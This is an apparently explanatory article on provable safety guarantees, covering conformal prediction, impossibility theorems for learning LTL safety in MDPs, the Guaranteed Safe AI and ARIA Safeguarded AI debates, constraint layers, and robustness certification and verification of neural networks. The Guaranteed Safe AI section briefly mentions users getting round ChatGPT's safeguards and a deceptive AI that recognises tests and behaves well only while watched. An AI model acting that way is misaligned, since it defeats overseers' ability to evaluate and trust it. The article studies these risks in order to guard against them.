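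This approach again replaces the model with the assumption that future cases come from the same distribution as the held-out data. Some versions also use statistical tests that are exact only if averages follow a normal distribution, so their confidence level is approximate. Designers can examine that approximation in their data or avoid it by using a more conservative bound.

### Conformal prediction

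The rule derived by refinement keeps the car safe as long as the network's estimate y of the gap is within 1 metre of the true gap, but refinement could not show that the estimate is that accurate. Conformal prediction, which grew out of work by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, uses recorded errors to calculate an error margin. It treats the network as a black box and can be used without knowing how the errors are distributed.

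Suppose engineers collect 999 new images with known gaps, one from each of 999 drives, and sort the network's errors by size. For a failure rate of 1%, conformal prediction takes the tenth-largest error as the margin. A new error is equally likely to fall into any of the 1,000 places in the ranking (ignoring ties), so the chance that it exceeds the tenth-largest is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. If the tenth-largest error is 1.3 metres, the rule u = y − 13 becomes u = y − 13.3.

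This 1% is an average over all the sets of 999 images the engineers might have collected, so it is weaker than a PAC guarantee. The set they do collect has about a 46% chance of giving a margin whose true failure rate exceeds 1%. Samari and colleagues mention variants with guarantees close to PAC. Here, the engineers can take the fifth-largest error instead, which keeps the true failure rate below 1% with more than 95% confidence.

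The guarantee also averages over easy and hard images. If a tenth of the images show fog, the margin could be too small for 9% of the foggy images and 0.1% of the rest and still meet the overall limit of 1%. During a week of fog, a car's margin would then be too small much more often than its engineers calculated. The engineers can set a separate margin for fog if they have enough foggy images and a reliable way to tell when it is foggy.

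Conformal prediction assumes that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This is slightly weaker than independence, but it still fails when the weather, the camera or the traffic changes. As with a Lipschitz constant, engineers can keep testing this assumption after deployment. If the car also has radar, they can compare the two estimates and count how often they differ by more than 1.3 metres. At a limit of 1%, it may take hundreds of readings to distinguish a rise in the error rate from chance, and the car acts on all of those readings.

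## What cannot be guaranteed without knowledge of the environment

Every data-driven method described so far needs an assumption about cases missing from the data, such as a Lipschitz constant or an unchanging distribution. A better algorithm cannot remove this need in general. In 2021, two groups of researchers independently proved that for a requirement as simple as "always x ≥ 10", no learning algorithm can offer a PAC guarantee that holds in every environment.

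### Markov decision processes and PAC learning

The proofs concern Markov decision processes (MDPs), the usual setting for reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. An MDP has a finite set of states, a starting state, a finite set of actions and, for every state s and action a, a probability P(s, a, s′) of moving to each next state s′. The next state is random, with probabilities that never change, whereas reactive synthesis treats the environment as an opponent that may make any permitted move. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the probability that the resulting run satisfies the specification.

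*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) considers an algorithm that knows the states and actions but not the transition probabilities. It can take an action, observe the next state, and return to the starting state any number of times. A PAC algorithm must, with confidence 1 − β, find a policy whose value is within ε of the best achievable (ε is a gap in value, not the probability of failure). The algorithm may hold a worse policy for at most N steps in total. Engineers must be able to calculate N in advance from ε, β, the specification and the number of states and actions, so N must not depend on the transition probabilities, which they don't know.

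Such algorithms exist for discounted rewards, where every step earns points and later points count for less. This is the most common objective in reinforcement learning. Alur and colleagues proved that no such algorithm exists for safety specifications.

### A fault too rare to find

Suppose the car has two control programs, A and B, and runs one of them each second. One never fails, and the other has a fault that crashes the car with probability p in each second it runs. The specification is that the car never crashes.

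The faulty program survives n seconds with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million, that is 99.9% after 1,000 seconds, 37% after a million and about 0.005% after ten million. The chance of staying safe forever is therefore 0, whereas with p = 0 it would be 1. With discounted rewards, by contrast, a tiny change in the probabilities changes a policy's value only slightly.

No single policy does well both when program A is faulty and when program B is faulty. Any infinite sequence of choices runs at least one of the programs infinitely often, and if that program is faulty, the car eventually crashes. So a policy's chance of staying safe if A is faulty and its chance if B is faulty add up to at most 1. A policy within 0.1 of the best in one case must therefore be far from the best in the other.

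The algorithm therefore has to find out which program is faulty, and only a crash can reveal this (preferably in a simulator). The probability of seeing no crash in N seconds of trials is at least (1 − p)ᴺ, and without a crash the algorithm can only guess. From this, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, derived a lower bound:

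N ≥ log(2β) / log(1 − p)

For β = 0.05, the bound is about 2,300 steps if p is one in a thousand, 2.3 million if p is one in a million and 2.3 billion if p is one in a billion. Whatever N the engineers choose in advance, p could be so small that N is not enough.

Testing a single program for a long time has the same weakness. About three million seconds without a crash rule out, at 95% confidence, a crash probability of one in a million or more per second. But the probability might still be one in a hundred million per second, in which case the program will eventually crash.

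### Which temporal-logic objectives an algorithm can learn

Yang and colleagues also showed that a PAC algorithm exists for an LTL formula exactly when the formula is finitary, meaning that there is a fixed number of steps after which one can always tell whether a run satisfies it. "x ≥ 10 at the next step" and "x ≥ 10 for the next 100 steps" are finitary. "Always", "eventually" and "infinitely often" place no limit on when the deciding event may occur, so requirements like "always x ≥ 10" and "infinitely often x ≤ 20" are not finitary.

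The proof relies on every other formula having an infinite run whose outcome is still undecided after any finite number of steps. For example, a car that keeps returning to a gap of 20 metres satisfies "infinitely often x ≤ 20", but after any number of returns it could still fall more than 20 metres behind and stay there. Yang and colleagues construct two environments that differ only in which of two actions leads to the wrong continuation, with a small probability p at each attempt. Telling these environments apart is as hard as finding the faulty program.

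They also ran existing learning algorithms on such examples, with p between 0.1 and 0.001 in the simplest one. The smaller p was, the more samples an algorithm needed to find a near-optimal policy 90% of the time. An engineer who doesn't know p can't tell whether the algorithm has had enough samples.

Many of these algorithms translate the LTL formula into rewards and then maximise them. Alur and colleagues point out that the translations preserve the best policy only if a parameter, such as the discount factor, is close enough to 1. How close depends on the unknown probabilities, so in practice people choose a large value and hope it is large enough.

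### Knowledge that restores a guarantee

The theorems apply to algorithms that must work in every MDP. An engineer who can exclude some MDPs may still get a guarantee.

Suppose engineers know that every possible event has a probability of at least 0.001 per second. Then 2,995 seconds without a crash are enough to conclude, at 95% confidence, that a program has no fault, because any fault would probably have caused a crash by then. This conclusion covers unlimited operation because it means the crash probability p is exactly 0. In 2014, Brázdil and colleagues presented a PAC algorithm that relies on a known minimum probability. But data cannot establish the minimum, because that would require ruling out rarer events. For many machines, 0.001 per second would also be far too high, because their parts fail much less often.

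Another option is to know the transition graph, which lists the possible transitions but not their probabilities. In the example, the graph would show which program can crash, so the algorithm could avoid that program without any trials. Fu and Topcu used this kind of knowledge in a PAC algorithm for LTL, also in 2014. The car's rule u ≤ x − 12 rests on similar knowledge, because the range of w from −2 to 2 covers what the other driver can do but not how often. However, a complete list of possible events is already a large part of a model, and omitting a single event can make the guarantee false.

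The algorithm in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) requires neither the graph nor a minimum probability, but it does need a number T, the ε-recurrence time. Under any policy that chooses its action from the current state alone, a run of T steps must, with probability at least 1 − ε, visit every state of some closed group twice. A closed group is a set of states that the process can never leave and within which it can get from any state to any other. A run of that length therefore usually shows how the process will behave forever. In the example with p equal to one in a million and ε = 0.05, T is about three million, roughly the number of steps within which the faulty program crashes with 95% probability. Supplying T gives the algorithm information about rare events that it could not get from data.

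The algorithm works as follows:

1. Assume that any action tried fewer than k times in a given state leads to certain success.
2. Compute the best policy under this assumption and run it for T steps from the start. The optimistic assumption draws the policy towards unfamiliar actions.
3. Once an action has been tried k times in a state, replace the assumption with the observed frequencies.
4. Stop when all actions are familiar in every state that the policy can reach within T steps.

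The number of samples needed is polynomial in T, 1/ε and the size of the MDP, but it can be very large. Perez and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small grid world with 12 states, 4 actions and T = 19, setting ε to 0.05 and β to 0.1. Their formula gives k ≈ 71 million for these values, and the policy is guaranteed only to be within 6ε, or 0.3, of the best. The run took about 40 minutes. Every policy they observed was optimal, so they suspect that k is larger than necessary. Since k grows with the square of T, a T of three million would be impractical.

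An engineer who knows only the minimum probability can calculate an upper bound on T, but it may be far too high. In the grid world, the minimum probability is 0.2, and the bound is about 22 billion instead of 19.

### Weaker objectives

Engineers can also require a car to be safe only until it is scrapped. This objective is finitary, so the theorems do not rule out a guarantee. Suppose a car will drive for 5,000 hours and its lifetime risk of a crash must be at most 1%. As with single drives, the engineers need 299 lifetimes without a crash for 95% confidence. That is about 170 years of driving, or two months for 1,000 cars driving day and night. The test needs no minimum probability or transition graph, but the conditions must stay the same.

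A fixed horizon changes what some formulas mean. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) note in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* that "infinitely often p" and "eventually always p" both reduce to "p holds at the end".

Discounted LTL keeps the infinite horizon but gives later events less weight. A run that first violates "always p" at step n scores 1 − λⁿ, where λ is a number below 1, and a run that never violates it scores 1. If p means "no crash", λ is 0.99 and each step takes one second, a crash after 1,000 seconds lowers the score by less than 0.0001. A faulty program with a one-in-a-million chance of crashing at each step scores about 0.9999 on average, while a program that never crashes scores 1. The algorithm doesn't have to tell two programs apart when their average scores differ by less than ε, which is why PAC learning becomes possible. But a crash after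 1,000 seconds is as serious for the passengers as an earlier one. Moving λ closer to 1 gives late crashes more weight but requires more samples.

Discounting can also give contradictory requirements a moderate score. No run satisfies "always p and eventually not p" in ordinary LTL. In the discounted version with λ = 0.99, a policy can score about 0.5 by keeping p true for 69 steps and then making it false. A designer therefore can't assume that a formula keeps its LTL meaning when it is discounted.

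A third option is to fix a time budget and accept whatever ε the algorithm achieves. Yang and colleagues point out that this ε may be 1, which would make the guarantee uninformative, like DARSY's guaranteed success probability of 0.000.

### World models for powerful AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, applies similar reasoning to AI systems that could cause catastrophes. It argues that testing can find faults but cannot show that none remain. For example, users got round ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect the use of powerful AI to create situations unlike those in the tests, and a deceptive system might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts.

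"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (Dalrymple et al., 2024) argues that high-assurance guarantees need a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. Without a world model, engineers can verify how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, but not whether an output will harm someone, because that depends on what happens afterwards.

How much the world model must cover varies greatly between their examples. For an AI that translates programs from C to Rust, it consists of the permitted inputs and the abilities of an attacker. For an AI that diagnoses diseases, it has to describe the human body and the environmental factors that cause illness. The paper grades world models from level 0 to level 5:

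| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against models made by people |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

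Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and understandable. They suggest listing possible behaviours and requiring safety for all of them, as the car's controller has to be safe for every w in its range. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of AI safety research priorities, also lists safety-by-design methods, which build safety in from the start.

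### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, and adds that even with such rules, it would be very difficult to get accurate enough models and data about the starting conditions. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the framework, names Dickson's critique and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the two most substantive.

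In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that some proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. For instance, researchers recently discovered RNA that assembles itself in the human gut, and they have little idea what it does.

How strong this example is depends on the specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If "certain pathogens" means a fixed list of sequences, a proof about the machine's software and hardware could be enough, without a model of the human body. A proof that the machine cannot make anything harmful would need the biology that Hatfield-Dodds describes.

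Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied to Dickson that the laws of physics governing everyday phenomena are fully known, and that each engineering discipline has formal models and design rules based on them. He also stressed that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems that they can prove safe. Where nobody can tell what is safe, he would keep people away from the system until its creator has shown that it is safe.

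The point about physics answers only part of the objection. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* itself acknowledges that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone cannot supply, and that deriving models from physics would take immense computation. The point about design is stronger, and it is the main idea of correct-by-construction development. It works well for things engineers build, such as locks, chips and programs, but helps less with the patients, drivers and ecosystems that those things affect.

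Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model partly by arguing that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proved safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound shrinks as n grows, and someone has to justify the value of ε.

They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This inference seems weak, because a planner can correct its course and needs to predict only what matters for its goal, whereas a safety proof has to cover every relevant way of causing harm. Finally, they reply that any approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich has proposed speaking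 of provable safety "modulo assumptions", which would remind readers that the proof depends on those beliefs.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple also designed a research programme around these ideas for the British agency ARIA. In Dalrymple's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the programme's technical aim was to show that advanced AI could be economically useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to serve a political aim, which was to help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a framework that first verifies the AI's safety.

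ARIA has since changed both parts of the plan. It cancelled the programme's machine-learning area and moved the £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models were improving faster than expected and would soon have many of the required abilities anyway. Ammann's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme aims to make society more resilient instead.

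Nora Ammann, the programme's director, keeps the combination of model, specification and proof. A specification might, for example, limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. The models must handle uncertainty whether or not the probabilities are known. As machines do more of the proving, people would concentrate on auditing the specifications and assumptions. Monitors would check whether observations still fit the model while the system runs.

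The first applications are in cybersecurity. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme in which formally verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers. One of the systems was a manned helicopter. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in 2025 was a verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. Energy, transport and medical devices may follow. Ammann suggests that verification of scientific models, such as those of the climate or epidemics, may have to check for consistency instead of correctness.

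The programme therefore starts where accurate models are easiest to obtain. This fits the critics' view better than the original plan did, although ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and to politics. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to develop verified software but denies that it can replace other work on AI safety.

### What the theorems settle in this dispute

The impossibility results support the claim that testing alone cannot guarantee unlimited safety in an unknown environment. They apply even when the algorithm can return to the start after every crash, which would be impossible after a real catastrophe. Yang and colleagues' result holds even for algorithms that can sample any action in any state.

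But the results do not show that a guarantee requires a full world model. In the example, a known minimum probability was enough, and a guarantee for one car's lifetime needed only enough trials under unchanged conditions. For powerful AI, the case for a world model therefore rests more on the other arguments, that conditions will change and that some failures are too harmful to observe even once.

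Dickson doubts that people can build accurate models from scientific knowledge. This objection is separate from the theorems, which limit what an algorithm can learn from samples. Scientific knowledge can sometimes exclude an event that no amount of sampling could rule out. For example, an engineer who knows how the zoo's turnstile locks does not need to watch three million visitors push against it. The relevant sciences would have to determine whether comparable knowledge exists for a hospital or an economy.

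The theorems also describe the worst case. Alur and colleagues note that existing algorithms for LTL often work well in practice, and suggest that realistic environments may have additional structure that makes learning possible. But good performance does not show what that structure is, and a guarantee requires stating it explicitly.

All these results take the specification as given. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* uses the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. To verify this, engineers would need a definition of harm and a very detailed model of what people do with the advice. Engineers could avoid much of the modelling by requiring only that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network.

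## Building constraints into a neural network

A neural network calculates its output from its input and a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights but doesn't prove anything about how the network will behave on new inputs. Engineers can still prove that the network satisfies its specification if they design it so that every possible setting of the weights does. The guarantee then holds even for the random weights the network has before training, so engineers can train it for whichever weights perform best and don't have to verify the finished network.

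### A safe output layer for the car

Suppose engineers want a network to choose the car's closing speed u, because it could learn a smoother driving style than a hand-written rule. Synthesis has already produced the safe limit, u ≤ x − 12. The engineers let the network calculate any number v between −2 and 5 and add one last step, an output layer:

u = min(v, x − 12)

At a gap of 15 metres, the limit is 3 metres a second, so the car closes in at v if v is 2, but at 3 if v is 4.5. As long as the gap is at least 10 metres, the limit is never below −2 metres a second, so the car can always achieve the resulting closing speed.

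The network can be trained with this layer in place, but an example has no effect on the weights when v is above the limit. For each weight, the training algorithm calculates a gradient, the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes. If v is below the limit, u equals v, so the gradients are the same as without the layer. If v is above the limit, a small change in v leaves u at x − 12, so the gradient is zero.

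This does no harm when the limit is the best permitted choice. But suppose the smoothest choice at a gap of 15 metres is u = 1 and v is 4.5. The car's speed of 3 is wrong by 2, yet this example cannot push v down. Other examples may do so, because they all share the same weights. If they don't, engineers can add a penalty to the training error whenever v exceeds the limit. They can also replace the minimum with a smooth function. If M is the smaller of 5 and x − 12, and s is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, then

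u = −2 + (M + 2)·s(v)

lies between −2 and M for any number v. Its gradient is never exactly zero, although it becomes tiny when v is far from 0, and u can approach the limit without ever reaching it.

### Several constraints at once

Many engineers use only the penalty, which makes violations rarer but does not rule them out. When there is one output and one limit, taking the smaller of the two can replace the penalty. But a robot that chooses both a speed and a turning rate may have to respect many limits at once, and correcting one violation can cause another.

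Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CAffNet*, present an output layer for any number of affine constraints. An affine constraint keeps a weighted sum of the outputs at or below a limit. Both the sum and the limit may depend on the network's input, as x − 12 depends on the gap. The layer works as follows:

1. If the raw output satisfies every constraint, return it unchanged.
2. Otherwise, take every group of constraints that is no larger than the number of outputs. For each group, move the raw output to a point where all constraints in the group hold with equality.
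3. Discard the points that violate any other constraint.
4. Return the remaining point that is closest to the raw output.

For example, suppose the robot's speed must be at most 3, its turning rate at most 2 and their sum at most 4, and the raw output is a speed of 4 and a turning rate of 3. Taking the constraints one at a time gives the points (3, 3), (4, 2) and (2.5, 1.5), and taking them in pairs gives (3, 2), (3, 1) and (2, 2). Only (2.5, 1.5), (3, 1) and (2, 2) satisfy all the constraints, and the layer returns (2.5, 1.5) because it is the closest to the raw output.

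The proof has to show that step 3 never discards every point. Affine constraints define a region with flat sides. If the region is not empty, it usually has a corner, and a group of constraints no larger than the number of outputs is enough to determine that corner. Step 2 tries this group, and the corner satisfies all the constraints because it belongs to the region. If the region has no corners, as with a strip that extends forever, the proof uses a whole edge or side instead.

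When a group leaves some freedom, another trainable network can shift the point along the edge or side. Zhao and colleagues also prove that if the underlying network can approximate any continuous function, CAffNet can approximate any continuous function that satisfies the constraints.

The drawback is that the number of groups can grow exponentially with the number of constraints. A follow-up, *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026), introduces CAffNet-Lite, which tries only single constraints and groups of the largest size. The guarantee still holds because the largest groups are enough to find a corner.

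In one test, networks learned to solve small optimisation problems with five unknowns, five inequalities and three equations. The table compares them with IPOPT, a conventional solver, and with HardNet, an earlier constraint layer.

| Method | Average objective (lower is better) | Equations violated | Time for 1,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPOPT | −0.349 | 0% | 25.7 s |
| Ordinary network with a penalty | −0.176 | 100% | 0.001 s |
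| HardNet with a penalty | −0.318 | 99.98% | 0.002 s |
| CAffNet | −0.343 | 0% | 1.30 s |
| CAffNet-Lite | −0.343 | 0% | 0.71 s |

CAffNet was about 20 times faster than the solver but about 1,100 times slower than the ordinary network. If each equation counts as two inequalities, there are 11 constraints, so CAffNet tries 1,023 groups of constraints and CAffNet-Lite tries 473. This reduction roughly matches the time CAffNet-Lite saves. The comparison puts HardNet at a disadvantage, because the test has more constraints than HardNet's proof allows.

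With only two outputs, the only possible groups are single constraints and pairs, so CAffNet-Lite saves no time. Both versions took about 11.3 seconds in a simulation of a robot that steers around three obstacles. The constraints come from a control barrier function, which is related to the barrier certificate and limits how fast the robot may approach an obstacle. Engineers usually set this limit by hand and correct the controller's actions afterwards. Zhao and colleagues instead trained the limit together with the controller. The average cost was 226, compared with 379 for a conventional filter with a well-chosen limit and 1,095 for one with a badly chosen limit. The cost of the trained version varied considerably between the five training runs, with a standard deviation of 95. CAffNet and CAffNet-Lite violated no constraints, while the ordinary network violated 2.7% of them.

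Training with the layer in place also affected whether the robot reached its goal. In a similar simulation in the CAffNet study, a robot given the layer only after training got stuck near an obstacle. The robot trained with the layer arrived near the goal without a collision, but its cost was about twice that of the ordinary network, which hit obstacles.

### Permitted sets with gaps

If an obstacle is straight ahead, a robot may steer left or right, but the average of the two would cause a collision. Affine constraints cannot express this choice, because any weighted average of two outputs that satisfy them also satisfies them. *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) therefore allows the permitted set to be several separate pieces, each with flat sides.

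In ShardNet, a small additional network estimates how far the raw output is from each piece. The output layer ignores pieces that are empty for the current input, picks the remaining piece with the smallest estimate, and moves the output to the nearest point in it. As long as at least one piece is not empty, the final output is always permitted, and a bad estimate can only move it further than necessary.

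Chung and Kousik tested ShardNet on a mass pushed along a line by a force. The network had to imitate a given control rule while keeping the mass's position and speed within a two-part region. Ordinary training reduced the imitation error to 0.000008, but the mass often left the region. A repair method, which retrains a network until it passes verification, removed the violations but raised the error to 0.8. ShardNet had an error of 0.3 and no violations.

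A controller must also avoid states from which no permitted action exists, so the region must be an invariant like the set W that synthesis computes. Chung and Kousik tried regions that other networks had learned, which consisted of thousands of pieces. When they verified the region first, ShardNet stayed safe in all 3,000 simulated runs. With an unverified region, 0.667% of the runs broke the safety constraints. The output layer still chose a permitted action whenever one existed in these runs, so the region caused the failures. They report no running times, but they name the search for the nearest point as the bottleneck and have tested only simple systems.

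### Robustness by a bounded Lipschitz constant

Image classifiers lack a full specification, but engineers can still require that the answer stay the same when the image changes slightly. *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis* (Kwiatkowska, 2025) describes a network that classified a red traffic light as green after one pixel was changed. A robustness certificate for an image guarantees that no change smaller than a given radius r alters the answer. The size of a change is usually its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all pixel values.

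One way to get such a certificate uses the network's Lipschitz constant L, which bounds how far the outputs can move when the input moves. A classifier calculates a score for each class and picks the highest. Let m be the margin between the top two scores. The answer can change only if this margin shrinks to zero. The shortest way for that to happen is that the top score falls by m/2 and the next one rises by m/2, which moves the scores by a distance of m/√2. So no change smaller than

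m / (√2·L)

can alter the answer. For m = 1.2 and L = 1, the radius is 0.85. Yusuke Tsuzuku and colleagues used this bound to train networks in 2018.

Designers of data-driven controllers had to assume or estimate a Lipschitz constant for an unknown plant, but network designers know every weight, so they can calculate an upper bound on the network's constant. They find the maximum factor by which each layer can stretch distances and multiply these factors together. This bound is useful because no efficient general method is known for computing the exact constant, a problem that *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes is NP-hard.

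For ordinary networks, the product is usually too large to give a useful guarantee. In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025), an ordinary network that reads handwritten digits has a bound of 140.6 and an accuracy of 96.5%, while a constrained network has a bound of 10.3 and an accuracy of 97.8%. With a margin of 1.2, the certified radius would be 0.006 for the ordinary network and 0.08 for the constrained one.

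Most designers of such networks go further and make every layer 1-Lipschitz, so that no layer can increase a distance. For instance, they use matrices that rotate their input without stretching it. L is then at most 1 for every permitted setting of the weights. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the certificate needs no computation beyond producing the answer, but training has to aim for large margins or the radius will be too small to be useful. They also point out that attention layers, the main components of language models, have no Lipschitz constant in their usual form, unlike the other standard layers.

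A certified answer is stable, but it can be wrong. If the network confidently mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, the certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake on all similar images. Likewise, if L is 1 metre per unit of image change for the network that estimates the car's gap, camera noise of size 0.5 shifts the estimate by at most half a metre, but the estimate may already have been 4 metres off. It is much harder to ensure that the network gives the right answer throughout the neighbourhood of every image. Kwiatkowska cites a proof by Pascale Gourdeau and colleagues that no algorithm can efficiently learn to do this for non-trivial concepts if the data may follow any distribution.

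### Randomised smoothing

Lipschitz-bounded networks need special layers, whereas randomised smoothing treats the classifier as a black box. The method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most frequent answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that if a noisy copy gets the winning answer with probability p, no change smaller than

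σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the outcome of the vote. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, it is 1.28, and the radius is 0.64.

To see why, we can picture the noisy copies as a cloud around the image. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the images with the winning answer from the rest. If 90% of the cloud lies on the winning side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre. Moving the image by less than this distance leaves more than half of the cloud on the winning side.

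Nobody knows p exactly, so engineers estimate it by sampling, and the certificate comes with a confidence level. If 900 of 1,000 copies get the same answer, p is at least about 0.87 with 99.9% confidence, which lowers the radius to roughly 0.55. Even if all 1,000 copies agree, the certified radius is no more than 1.23, and certifying a radius of 1.9 takes 100,000 copies that all agree. But this statistical guarantee avoids the main weakness of guarantees based on recorded drives. The engineers generate the noise themselves, so they know that the samples are independent and which distribution they follow.

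Researchers compare such methods by certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and certifies up to a given radius. A common test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues certified 71% of its test images at a radius of 0.5. They used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise from each copy before passing it to an existing classifier. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses the same classifier and reports its ordinary accuracy as 88.6%. In that paper's experiments, taking five votes instead of one raised certified accuracy but lowered ordinary accuracy. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) set new records for certified accuracy on ImageNet and two smaller collections by training the classifier to cope with the diffusion model's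 errors.

Lipschitz-bounded networks have long done poorly on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them to between one and two billion weights and improved certified accuracy over earlier Lipschitz networks by up to 8% at a radius of 1. The networks' certificates hold with certainty and need no voting.

These radii are small. An ImageNet photograph at the usual size has about 150,000 pixel values, each between 0 and 1. A change of size 0.5 spread evenly over all of them shifts each value by about a third of one of the 255 brightness steps in a normal image file. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of size 1.7, so a radius of 0.5 or 1 would not rule out every one-pixel failure like the one with the traffic light.

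### Verifying a network after training

Engineers can also train a network without constraints and verify it afterwards. The simplest verification method is interval bound propagation, which calculates a range for each neuron from the ranges in the previous layer.

Suppose a network has one input z between −1 and 1. Its two neurons calculate max(0, z) and max(0, −z), and its output is their sum. The specification requires an output of at most 1.5. The output never exceeds 1, because the two neurons are never positive at the same time. But interval bound propagation keeps a separate range of 0 to 1 for each neuron, so it gives a range of 0 to 2 for the output and can't prove that the network meets the specification.

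A verifier can fix this by splitting the input range. For z between −1 and 0, the first neuron is 0 and the second is at most 1, so the output is at most 1. The same bound holds for z between 0 and 1 by symmetry, which proves the specification. A verifier can also bound each neuron with a sloping line instead of a fixed range. For z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is at most (1 + z)/2, and max(0, −z) is at most (1 − z)/2. These two bounds add up to 1, so the verifier doesn't need to split the range.

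The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines both ideas and can process tens of thousands of pieces of the input range at once on a graphics processor. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a trained controller and a model of its plant together. However, deciding whether a robustness property holds is NP-complete for networks whose neurons have the form max(0, …), and in the worst case the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

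*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the progress of verifiers. The networks ranged in size from about 100 weights to 138 million. For each task, a tool received a network and a property, and had to prove the property or find a counterexample within a time limit. The table gives the results for the main track. The last two columns count wrong answers, including missing counterexamples, first under strict rules and then under rules that tolerate rounding errors of up to a millionth.

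| Tool | Proved | Counterexample found | Total solved | Wrong (strict) | Wrong (tolerant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,082 | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,055 | 2,437 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,018 | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 926 | 946 | 1,872 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 810 | 786 | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 317 | 1,439 | 55 | 437 |
| NNV | 747 | 354 | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |

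SobolBox made most of the mistakes because it tests well-chosen samples and reports a property as true if none of them violates it. α,β-CROWN also won in 2026, against twelve other tools, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

The number of weights is a poor measure of how hard a task is. Some tasks for the largest network, an image classifier, allowed changes to only one pixel, and another network with up to 67 million weights had only two inputs. The vision transformers, which use attention layers, had fewer than 80,000 weights and an ordinary accuracy of about 60%. In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (2025), Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues point out that large language models can have hundreds of billions of weights, over a thousand times as many as the largest network in the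 competition.

### Certified training

If verification fails, engineers have to retrain the network and verify it again, and correcting one counterexample may create others. Certified training reduces this risk by including the verifier's bounds in the training error. In the example with two neurons, ordinary training would use the actual output, which is at most 1, while certified training would use the calculated upper bound of 2. Training would then favour weights that give a low bound.

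This approach is a compromise between verification and construction. The network's architecture does not guarantee the property, and some weight settings still violate it, so engineers must check the trained network for each input of interest. But the check is quick and more likely to succeed because the network was trained to pass it.

Training with these simple bounds reduces ordinary accuracy, and Dolcetti and colleagues, citing earlier work, describe the reduction as drastic. One reason is that training may reject safe weights because the bounds are too loose to prove them safe. A more precise verifier used after training can recover part of this loss, but it takes more computing time.

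### Where the guarantees break

All these methods work only for properties that engineers can state in terms of the network's inputs and outputs. The car's output layer works because the gap x is one of its inputs, but nobody can write such a property for recognising pedestrians.

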